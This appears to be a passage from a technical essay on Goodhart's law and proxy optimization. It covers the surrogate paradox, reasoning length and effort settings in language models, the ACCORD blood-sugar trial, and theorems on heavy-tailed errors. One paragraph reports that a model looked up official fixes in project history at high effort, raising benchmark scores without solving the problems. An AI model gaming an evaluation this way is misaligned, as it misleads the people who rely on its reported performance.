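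The usual example is a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular rhythms in the lower chambers of the heart. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that the drug reduced arrhythmias in clinical trials and won approval. Researchers expected it to save lives because patients with arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, but follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. The case shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome. It is weaker evidence against causal surrogates in particular, because the paper reports the link between arrhythmias and death as an association.

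The paradox can arise even with a causal surrogate if the treatment has a second effect. A drug might prevent two deaths per 100 patients by suppressing arrhythmias but cause three by damaging the heart in some other way. One more patient in every 100 would then die, even though suppressing arrhythmias saves lives. Similarly, Wadlow's disorder made him taller, which helps in basketball, but it also took away much of the use of his legs. His story therefore doesn't show that height itself starts to hurt performance beyond some point.

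Even when a treatment works only through the surrogate, it may change the surrogate in the wrong people. Suppose lower blood pressure would shorten life by one month in 60 patients out of 100 and lengthen it by five months in the other 40. Lowering everyone's blood pressure would then add 1.4 months of life on average. But a drug that lowers it only in the 60 would reduce average blood pressure and shorten life by an average of 0.6 months across all 100 patients.

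A turning point also produces the paradox. In the quadratic example, increasing h raised the target in every experiment, but a treatment that increases h from 2 to 20 lowers the target from 3.6 to 0.

A causal test of a proxy measures what happens to the target when someone changes the proxy. An optimizer changes the proxy by some particular means, which may have effects of its own. If the optimizer chooses among the available means only by how much they raise the proxy, it does not screen out the harmful ones. Such a side effect, or an unlucky pattern of responses, can also do damage at ordinary values of the proxy, so the surrogate paradox is a wider problem than the extremal effect.

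Showing that a surrogate causes the outcome isn't enough to rule out the surrogate paradox, so statisticians have looked for extra conditions. Chen and colleagues define a "consistent surrogate" as one that avoids the paradox, and work out when a surrogate qualifies. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* proposes conditions that researchers can test using observed data alone. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that testing a surrogate under either of the standard causal frameworks doesn't fully rule out the paradox.

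### Whether overshooting is a kind of gaming

One objection to sorting responses into improvement and gaming is that overshooting is neither. Suppose a rule scores people using the straight line, and a woman raises her h from 2 to 20. Her score rises from 3.7 to 36.1, but the target falls from 3.6 to 0. By Miller and colleagues' informal definitions, this isn't improvement, because the target fell, and it isn't gaming, because the target changed.

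The objection doesn't work against their formal definition, which counts everything short of improvement as gaming. If everyone responds as she does, the average change in the target, I(f), is −3.6, so the rule incentivizes gaming.

Calling both responses "gaming" puts very different cases under one name. An applicant who opens a credit card to please a lender looks more creditworthy without becoming so. The woman who raised h did what the rule rewarded, but she changed a feature that affects the target. The lender should remove credit cards from the score, while a designer who removed h would lose the only feature that can improve the target. That designer should instead stop rewarding increases in h beyond 10. It is therefore clearer to call the woman's response "overshooting" and keep "gaming" for responses that leave the target unchanged.

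The formal definition uses an average, so it can also hide overshooting. Suppose 90 people respond to the rule by raising h from 1 to 2, which raises their target from 1.9 to 3.6, while ten people go from 2 to 20, which lowers theirs. The average change is about +1.2, so by this definition the rule incentivizes improvement. The ten would count as worse off under Miller and colleagues' second definition, which applies to people with a given set of features, but a designer would have to check each group to notice.

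Both definitions also compare the result only with the starting point. A move from h = 2 to h = 17 counts as improvement because the target rises from 3.6 to 5.1. But the target reached 10 at h = 10, and every step after that lowered it. A rule can therefore incentivize improvement in the formal sense while causing a great deal of overoptimization.

### The causal reply and the limit of data

A defender of causal proxies can answer that none of these examples counts against causal reasoning. Miller and colleagues allow any function as an equation in a causal model, including V = 2h − 0.1h², and a designer who had that equation would know what setting h to 20 does. On this view, the designer in the example made a factual mistake by assuming that the slope between 0 and 2 held for all h. The causal test was sound, but the designer had only part of the causal knowledge it requires.

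The details of the framework support this reply. In Miller and colleagues' proof that people can improve a target by changing its causes, people move the cause to the value where its effect is greatest. In the quadratic example that value would be h = 10, and the rule from their main proof would reward people only for being at 10. The cost functions they discuss assign higher costs to actions that raise the target more and no cost to actions that don't raise it. A person at h = 2 would then incur the same cost by going to 5 as to 15, since the target is 7.5 at both, and no cost by going to 20. So the framework can easily represent a turning point. It can also represent how badly a straight-line score would do, because everyone could overshoot at no cost.

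The same reply applies to the other mechanisms. A full causal model of the recommendation system would include the shared resources, and one of the drug would include its second effect on the heart.

This reply is correct, but it gives up much of what made causal proxies attractive. The original, practical advice was to find out whether a feature causes the target and, if it does, to reward people for raising it. The reply instead requires knowing the whole curve, including at values nobody has yet reached. *Goodhart Taxonomy* already separates the two problems. It recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal only as a remedy for the causal Goodhart effect. For the extremal effect, it recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that the option lies far outside the conditions in which the designer learned the proxy.

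Data from ordinary conditions can't supply the missing part of the curve. Suppose a second world has the same relation as the quadratic example up to h = 2, where the curve smoothly joins a straight line with a slope of 1.6. Observational data and randomized experiments with h between 0 and 2 would give the same results in both worlds, so no statistical method could tell the worlds apart from such data alone, no matter how much there was. But at h = 20, the target is 0 in the first world and 32.4 in the second.

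Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study this problem for prediction. They start from the well-known result that a predictor using the true causal function has the smallest worst-case error when any intervention on the features is possible. They show that learning such a predictor from data requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function if the interventions go beyond the values in the training data.

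One assumption that allows extrapolation is that the function is smooth and continues in a straight line outside the observed range. Christiansen and colleagues provide a method, NILE, that recovers the causal function when this is true. In the second of the two worlds above, the assumption would give the right answer. In the first, it would give 32.4 when the true answer is 0. The error would come from the assumption rather than the method, and nothing in the data could have shown that the assumption was wrong.

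This limit goes further than the one in Miller, Milli and Hardt's theorem, which experiments can overcome. An experiment on values between 0 and 2 can establish the direction of cause and effect, but not the value of the target at h = 20. Finding that value without further assumptions requires testing h = 20, and in a case like a drug overdose, the test itself would cause the harm.

Bodik (2024), in *Extreme Treatment Effect*, tries to estimate effects at extreme doses without such trials. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, and could be applied to overdoses, extreme river flows and very high temperatures. It too needs assumptions to identify an effect beyond the observed range. Extrapolation may therefore be possible, but its conclusions depend on what is assumed about extreme values.

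A more cautious designer could raise h a little at a time and measure the target at each step. This works well in the quadratic example. At h = 4 the target is 6.4 and the line predicts 7.3, a gap of 0.9, when no earlier gap had exceeded 0.07. The designer could refit the curve long before reaching the turning point, much as the learner in Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues' model refits its weights after people respond.

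Small steps are less useful against a change in regime. In the earlier example with a boundary at 10, the proxy is exactly right at 9.9 and too high by 8 at 10.1. The designer would get no warning before the drop. If they measured the target at each step, they could notice the drop and go back, if the damage is reversible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. It adds that Goodhart effects don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always lower the target. Whether optimizing a causally valid proxy lowers the target depends largely on what the optimizer can do. In the quadratic example, if no available action could raise h above 8, the designer could use the straight line as a reward and the target would never fall.

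## Whether real causes stop helping within an optimizer's reach

The quadratic example and its turning point are hypothetical. We need measurements to find out whether real causes become harmful and, if so, whether that happens at values anyone actually reaches.

As a cause increases, the target can rise throughout the tested range, level off, or turn down. If the target rises throughout, rewarding the cause works as intended. If it levels off, increasing the cause past that point wastes resources but doesn't lower the target. Overoptimization happens only if the target turns down. These shapes are hard to tell apart at the edge of the data, since a curve that is still rising at the largest tested value may turn down just beyond it, and a small decline may be noise.

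### Reasoning length as a cause of accuracy

The length of a language model's reasoning is the case with the most measurements. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers measure the length of this chain in steps or in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They can control it by capping the number of tokens or by using the effort setting that most providers now offer, which typically runs from low to high and sometimes to "xhigh" and "max". The target is accuracy and the proxy is the amount of reasoning, so a user who always chooses the highest setting is optimizing the proxy.

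In the ordinary range, reasoning clearly improves accuracy. Researchers can isolate its effect by changing the reasoning setting while keeping the model and questions the same. In the maze test of *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with reasoning turned off, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at xhigh. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found a sharp threshold for individual questions, with models succeeding only when the chain of thought exceeded a certain number of tokens. The effect isn't universal, since the Claude models in the maze test solved between two and six mazes at every setting.

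### Why more steps can lower accuracy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, give a simple model in which accuracy must eventually fall. A task consists of T operations, which the language model splits into N steps. At each step it has to pick the right sub-question and then answer it correctly. The chance of a correct final answer is

A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ,

where M measures how many operations the model can handle in one step, C is the greatest difficulty it was trained for, and α is a constant. More steps make each sub-question easier, which raises the second factor. But every step is also another chance to pick the wrong sub-question.

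Suppose that α = 1, that the model would be wrong half the time if it answered in one step (T/M = 0.5), and that it picks the wrong sub-question 2% of the time at each step (T/C = 0.02). Accuracy is then 49% with one step, 54% with three, 49% with ten and 22% with fifty. For a stronger model with T/M = 0.1, a single step is best and gives 88%. Wu and colleagues prove that the best number of steps grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks as the model gets more capable.

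The formula assumes that a model never corrects its earlier mistakes. If a model does correct them, extra steps can remove errors as well as add them, so accuracy does not necessarily fall.

In an experiment that fits the formula well, Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to add up lists of numbers in a specified number of steps. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. Because the researchers set the number of steps, this is good evidence that the extra steps themselves lowered accuracy.

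They then trained the same kind of model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The model moved toward five steps. An optimizer rewarded for the number of steps would have moved toward 24, where accuracy is 28 points lower. The optimizer can easily reach the turning point here, and whether it goes past it depends on the reward.

Their evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. They used models from the Qwen2.5 series to generate 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for the smallest model to four for the largest, and the largest model scored as much as 40 points higher at its best length than at the longest. However, they chose the best length from the same results, which exaggerates its advantage.

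### Separating length from trouble

Long chains of thought are often less accurate than short ones, but this doesn't show that length causes the errors, because a model may write more when it is stuck. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts at the same question. The longest were on average 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points less accurate than randomly chosen attempts, depending on the model. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this gap, but an attempt that goes wrong early may still be long because it went wrong.

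Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used two designs that help to separate these explanations. In one, they let models reason freely and ranked five answers to each question by length, and in the other, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. The results often differed. On logic-grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell consistently with length when it reasoned freely, but rose, fell and then recovered as the requested amount of reasoning grew.

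One decline appeared in both designs. Gema and colleagues told models something like "you have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were, which was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to around 85–90% as it reasoned longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements, but only when it reasoned freely.

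Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find declines, and found none on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Better information can also remove a decline. When models used students' habits to predict their grades, longer reasoning led the models to give less weight to hours of study, which best predicted grades, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the models a few students with their actual grades largely prevented this shift.

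A more direct test is to cut the same chain of thought at different points. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six open models on mathematics, science and programming questions and generating 16 answers from each point. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Among the steps that did change it, the share that lowered it grew as the chain went on, and in some later stretches more steps lowered accuracy than raised it.

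On average, the complete chain was 9.03 points less accurate than the best point along it. That figure probably overstates the harm. An average chain had about 30 cutting points, and 16 answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy at each. If the true accuracy were 50% everywhere and the errors were independent, the best of 30 estimates would typically be about 75%, so there would be a gap of about 25 points even with no decline. (The gap would be much smaller for questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.) This is the regressional effect again, because choosing the highest estimate also selects for luck. The results are therefore stronger evidence that accuracy levels off than that it declines.

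In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) also lengthened the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early, and they cut it off when it reached its token budget. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. On 198 science questions, the same model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% by 16,000, a drop of about five questions. An earlier paper that used such methods, *s1* (2025), reported that gains eventually flattened, or that the method stopped working because the model ran out of space in its context window.

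The best length can also vary between similar tests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested how well models understand people's beliefs. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens on one test and 1,000 on another.

### Effort settings in current models

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. Several 2026 papers vary the effort setting on newer models, and their results include all three shapes.

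*Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests how well agents handle long spatial tasks, and *CLASHarness* (2026) tests them on computer tasks that involve conflicts with other agents. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests scientific judgment by asking for numerical ranges. Scores improve as the ranges get narrower and contain the true value more often. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on mathematics, science and programming, including 89 tasks in a computer terminal. *Reveree* (2026) tests agents at reverse engineering, or working out how a program works without its source code.

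| Test | Model | Result by effort setting | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mine Odyssey* | Claude Opus 5 | 35.0% at low, 50.6% at max | Rising throughout |
| *SciResearch-Eval* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Score 2.9 times better than default at high, 28 times at xhigh, no further gain at max | Leveling off |
| *CLASHarness* | Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% at low, 25.3% at medium, 25.2% at high | Leveling off |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% at low, 95.6% at xhigh | Nearly level throughout |
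| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 of 89 tasks at high, 73 at xhigh | Turning down, possibly by chance |
| *Reveree* | An Opus model | 51.7% at low, 48.3% at high, 44.8% at xhigh | Turning down, possibly by chance |

How performance changes with the setting depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 kept improving up to the highest setting in *Mine Odyssey*, where its output grew from about 73,000 to 250,000 tokens per task. In *CLASHarness* it barely improved, and the difference between the low and high settings was not statistically significant.

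The declines are all small. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight terminal tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed, but Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. When they examined four runs per task on another programming benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The *Reveree* percentages match 15, 14 and 13 challenges out of 29, so that decline may reflect a difference of only two challenges. In the same test, two OpenAI models did worse at medium effort than at their starting setting, but did best at the highest setting.

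Mühlbacher (2026), in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, also found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored worse at high effort than at low on his company's research benchmark. In the study of deictic ambiguity, three increases in effort lowered accuracy, including Claude Opus 4.6's increase from high to max. More reasoning probably hurts recent models sometimes, but the evidence that accuracy levels off is much stronger than the evidence that it falls substantially.

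The results for Claude Opus 5.5 show that extrapolating can also underestimate later gains. In a preregistered test, most of the improvement came between the high and xhigh settings, where the model's median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens. Someone who tested only up to high would have seen a modest benefit.

Raising the effort setting can lead a model to look up answers as well as reason for longer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in a project's history on 15.9% of programming tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent improvement at high effort was therefore probably copying, which raises the benchmark score without showing that the model can solve the problem.

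Training can also move the point at which more reasoning stops helping. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained models to reason within a fixed number of tokens, then tested them on AIME problems with other budgets. A Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token budget gained 31.1 percentage points in accuracy at that budget, but with 64,000 tokens it did 25.0 points worse than before training. A developer who tested only at the training budget would have missed this loss. A turning point or plateau measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

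### Budgets in the millions of tokens

The strongest counterexample to a general turning point comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. These budgets include the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so they aren't directly comparable with the reasoning lengths above.

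Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased average performance by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million increased average performance by 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. All ten models tested on a set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. But raising the budget beyond the usual maximum added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and equally little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

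These curves can level off but can't turn down, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and McFadyen and colleagues counted only the best one. In runs without feedback, they also tried scoring only the first or only the last answer, which lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models replaced correct answers with worse ones, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

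Whether extra reasoning does harm thus depends partly on whether anything preserves a good answer once the model has found it. Sun and colleagues tested a policy of starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check rejected the first result. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. With such a check, performance can level off instead of declining as effort increases. But a reliable check measures the target directly, and people use proxies mainly when they can't measure the target.

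The length of the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning behind it, plausibly has a turning point too. More detail can make an answer more useful, but too much can bury the useful part. Gao, Schulman and Hilton illustrate this possibility with ever-longer answers, but they don't measure a turning point.

### Very low blood-sugar targets

Outside AI, the best-known case is a clinical trial called ACCORD. Doctors treating type 2 diabetes track HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin that has glucose attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The target is the patient's health, and the proxy is a low HbA1c.

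There was good reason to think that lowering blood sugar improves health. In UKPDS, a 1998 trial described in the review *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, strict control of blood sugar reduced damage to small blood vessels in newly diagnosed diabetes patients. It may also have helped large vessels, which matter most for heart attacks and strokes.

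ACCORD tested whether lowering HbA1c further would help more. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes how the trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients, with an average age of 62, to one of two HbA1c targets. Doctors tried to get one group below 6% using at least two drugs, and to keep the other between 7.0% and 7.9%. Patients' HbA1c averaged about 8.3% at the start. According to *Glycemic control, HbA1c variability, and major cardiovascular adverse outcomes*, they had lived with diabetes for an average of ten years and had cardiovascular disease or other risk factors for it.

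The stricter target improved the proxy, but more patients died. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the intensive group reached 6.4%, while the other group stayed above 7%. In the intensive group, 257 patients died, compared with 203 in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly one extra death for every 100 patients treated intensively. The review of hypoglycemia puts the increase in mortality at 20%. The organizers ended the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, well before the trial's planned end.

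Strict control may also have had some benefit. *Association between estimated glucose disposal rate and major adverse cardiovascular events* states that it reduced nonfatal heart events, but the study of HbA1c variability summarizes the trial as showing no reduction in death or nonfatal cardiovascular events. The two may describe different measures, since the trial's main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. If nonfatal heart events did fall while deaths rose, someone who looked only at the nonfatal events would have thought the treatment was working.

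It is less clear that low blood sugar itself caused the deaths. The intensive group had more episodes of severe hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar), and the review reports that researchers linked the harm to these episodes. But later analyses found that a starting HbA1c above 8.5%, nerve damage and past aspirin use independently predicted death. These traits predated the treatment, so they aren't evidence that hypoglycemia was the cause, though patients who had them may simply have been sicker. The intensive group also took more drugs, which could themselves have been harmful.

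A reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts for patients who switched treatment during the trial and, as its title indicates, concludes that intensive therapy protected against death. That conclusion relies on the adjustment, whereas the original count of 257 deaths against 203 compares the groups as randomly assigned. The original result is therefore better evidence about what happens when doctors pursue the stricter target, and the reanalysis is an attempt to estimate the therapy's effect on patients who actually receive it.

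ACCORD is an example of a real turning point if low blood sugar caused the harm, but it is another example of the surrogate paradox if the drugs did. A less strict target would address the first problem, and safer drugs would address the second.

We can't locate a turning point from ACCORD in either case. The trial assigned patients to blood sugar targets, not fixed levels, and the intensive group's HbA1c never reached its target of below 6%. We also can't combine its results with those of UKPDS into a single curve, because UKPDS studied newly diagnosed patients and its clearest benefit was to small blood vessels. ACCORD does show that doctors using ordinary drugs could push a well-supported proxy far enough to cause more deaths, before reaching their target.

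## The view that the tail of the error decides the outcome

Turning points and regime changes make a proxy fail by changing how the target responds to it. Other researchers locate the danger in the error X. They argue that a proxy U = V + X can fail even if more of the cause always brings more of the target V, because selecting for a high U selects for large errors as well as high targets. The harm depends mostly on the tail of the error's distribution.

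### Selection that disappoints but still helps

In the exam example, half of the admitted applicants' apparent advantage was error, because knowledge and error were independent and normal with equal spreads. If V and X are both standard normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same regressional effect gives

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

When the proxy is 6, the target therefore averages 3. If the spreads differ, the target's average share of the proxy is the target's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's standard deviation is twice the target's, that share is a fifth.

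A target of 3 is still a very good result, even if it is less than the expected 6, since only about one case in 740 has a target that high. Selecting harder also continues to help, with the average target rising to 4 at a proxy value of 8. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe a proxy like this as inefficient but not doomed.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this effect is too mild to count as Goodhart's law. The law concerns measures that stop being good measures, or regularities that collapse under pressure, and neither happens here. If seven-foot basketball players are on average better than those who are 6 feet 3 inches, then height is still a useful guide among very tall people, though it was never a perfect one. Everyone already knows that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results. The post would reserve the name for losses beyond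 those the imperfect correlation makes unavoidable.

The post concedes that the correlation between proxy and target usually falls within a selected group. When the target and the error are both standard normal, the correlation is 0.71 in the whole population and 0.30 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. The post also grants that people may underestimate how often the highest scorers on one variable are not the highest on another. In a comment, Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had drawn this connection more clearly than the original list of four kinds.

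That exchange is mostly about a name. A better reply is that the effect is mild because the errors are normally distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the reassuring picture "a little too rosy" because very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. With other error distributions, selecting harder can undo all the earlier gains.

### A rare large error

Suppose V is still standard normal, but X is 0 with probability 0.99, and +100 or −100 with probability 0.005 each, independently of V. The error averages zero, and the proxy is exactly right in 99 cases out of 100. A designer who checked 100 random cases would have a 37% chance of finding no error.

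| Cases kept | Share of all cases | Share of kept cases with an error of +100 | Average V | Average V if there were no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U above 1 | 16.2% | 3% | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| U above 2 | 2.8% | 18% | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| U above 3 | 0.63% | 79% | 0.69 | 3.28 |
| U above 4 | 0.50% | 99% | 0.03 | 4.23 |

The average target rises at first because most high scores are accurate. But every threshold in the table keeps all the cases with an error of +100, since their scores are near 100 whatever their target. These cases make up 0.5% of the population and have an average target of zero. Accurate cases with a score above 1 make up 15.7% of the population, but those above 3 make up only 0.13% and those above 4 only 0.003%, so a strict threshold selects mostly errors.

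The average target peaks at about 1.95, when the threshold is also about 1.95 and roughly 3% of cases remain. Raising the threshold slightly removes the cases that score just above it. Nearly all of these are accurate, so their target equals the threshold. Removing them therefore raises the average until the threshold exceeds it, and lowers it afterward.

The only change is in which cases the optimizer picks. The relation between the true quantity and its effects is the same, and no individual case has got worse.

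A designer who knew how the errors were distributed could avoid the problem by ranking cases by their expected target instead of their score. Cases that score exactly 3 have an average target of 3, while cases that score 100 have an average target of 0, so this ranking would put the threes above the hundreds. But the designer rarely knows the distribution of large errors, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that calculating the expected error is often computationally infeasible.

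The decline eventually reverses. The average target stays near zero until the threshold approaches 100, then climbs to 0.80 among cases above 100 and 2.37 among cases above 102. By then every remaining case has an error of +100, and since no larger error exists, further selection can act only on V. Only about one case in 8,800 scores above 102, so this second rise appears only under very strong selection. If larger errors were always available, it would never happen.

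### Which errors take over

Kwa and colleagues give general conditions for failure and success when an optimizer keeps only cases with U above a threshold t, and t grows without limit. (They prove related results for training with a KL penalty.) Their Theorem 5 describes failure. It assumes that V and X are independent and that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, meaning that for two independent draws X₁ and X₂, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞;
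- the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In other words, the selected group ends up with no better a target than a random group, which is catastrophic Goodhart.

The second condition contains a 2 because, for large x, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is about 2P(X > x). The condition therefore requires that when two errors add up to more than a large x, one of them almost always exceeds x by itself. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Power laws satisfy it, and so do lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal.

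The same logic applies to a target V and an error X. A sum of 6 can come from V and X both being 3, or from one being 6 and the other 0. If both are standard normal, the even split has about 8,100 times the probability density of the uneven one, so high scores usually come from moderately high values of both. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which fall off much more slowly. The uneven split then has 2.8 times the density of the even one for a sum of 6, and 63 times for a sum of 100.

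If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the average target is still half the proxy, as in the normal case, but each very high score is almost all target or almost all error, with equal probability. A small difference in tail heaviness then has a large effect. As the threshold rises, high scores come almost entirely from the error if its tail is heavier, or from the target if the target's tail is sufficiently heavier.

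To prove Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues use a slowly growing function h(t) to split the possible values of V into four ranges.

- If V is below −h(t), then X has to exceed t + h(t). Both are unlikely, so these cases contribute almost nothing.
- If V is between −h(t) and h(t), the error does nearly all the work. The tail of X is so flat that the chance of a big enough error is about the same for every V in this range, so selection hardly changes the distribution of V.
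- If V is between h(t) and t − h(t), both quantities are moderately large, which is the unlikely compromise.
- If V is above t − h(t), the target does nearly all the work, but its tail is too light for this to happen often.

In the limit only the range around zero matters, and there the average of V is close to its overall average.

Theorem 6 describes success. It again assumes independence, and it requires that

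P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞,

so that each further unit of error becomes incomparably rarer than the last. A normal error meets this condition. Its chance of exceeding 5 is less than 1% of its chance of exceeding 4, and the ratio keeps shrinking. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. The proof compares two groups of high scorers. For a case with V below some level c to pass the threshold, X must exceed t − c. A case with V above c + 1 needs only an X above t − c − 1, which becomes overwhelmingly more likely as t grows. Cases below c therefore disappear from the selected group, and this is true for any c.

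Theorem 6 also covers the example with errors of ±100, because an error with a maximum has the lightest possible tail. But both theorems describe what happens in the limit, so they can mislead at finite thresholds. An optimizer in that example who stopped at a threshold of 50 would see total failure.

Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. They are light-tailed, but their probability density falls by the same factor with each added unit of error, so the ratio in Theorem 6 doesn't go to zero. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with a mean of 1, the average target levels off at 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error that averages 0.1, the average target rises to about 0.90 and stays there however strict the selection becomes.

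If the error and the target V are independent, selection at least never leaves the average V below its starting point. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the 2023 post, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, a case passes the threshold t if V is at least t − x. Discarding the low values of V can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds overall.

One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that a return to the starting point does no harm and that a developer might take the theorem as reassurance. Kwa and Thomas answered that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. They added that the starting point may be bad. If a safety method leaves a model no safer than before, the developer has a serious problem.

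### How strictly to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between proxy and target among the top fraction α of cases. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls close to zero and further selection is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further selection does harm. Exponential error produces the weak form, and power-law error produces the strong form when the target has a maximum.

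The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the average amount by which errors exceed a level grows with that level. If the error has a density proportional to x⁻³·⁵, the average excess is two-thirds of the level. Suppose the target V lies between 0 and 1 and the threshold for the score is 10. A case with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such cases have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. A case with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and the average score of such cases is 16.7. The worse selected cases therefore score higher on average, and raising the threshold removes a larger share of the better ones.

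From this analysis El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule for how far one can safely go. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and target over all cases, then it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

which is also the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule advises against being stricter than the top 49% (the formula gives 48.4%). At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. Few real measures come anywhere near that.

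The rule is a rough guide because it leaves out constants that matter. With a uniform target and the error density above, direct calculation shows that at correlation 0.9 the average target is highest when selecting the top 10%, where it reaches 0.90 on the scale from 0 to 1. Selecting the top 49% would give only 0.75. At correlation 0.99, the best fraction is about 3.5%. The overall pattern still holds, since selecting more strictly than these fractions lowers the average target, which eventually returns to 0.5.

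The safe fraction also depends on the assumed distributions. If the target and error are normal and the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the target, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimate implies that the proxy stays informative until selection reaches roughly one case in 50 billion. If both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, selection still eventually does harm. In one of their examples, the decline starts at about one case in four million, although the rule would put the limit at one in 256. Two proxies with the same overall correlation can therefore have very different limits, and a correlation measured on ordinary cases doesn't show which limit applies.

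For lognormal error and a target between 0 and 1, their numerical results suggest that the average target rises, falls, and then rises above its first peak. They warn that these computations may be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary, because lognormal error is subexponential and so, by Theorem 5, the target must eventually return to its mean.

### When the error depends on the target

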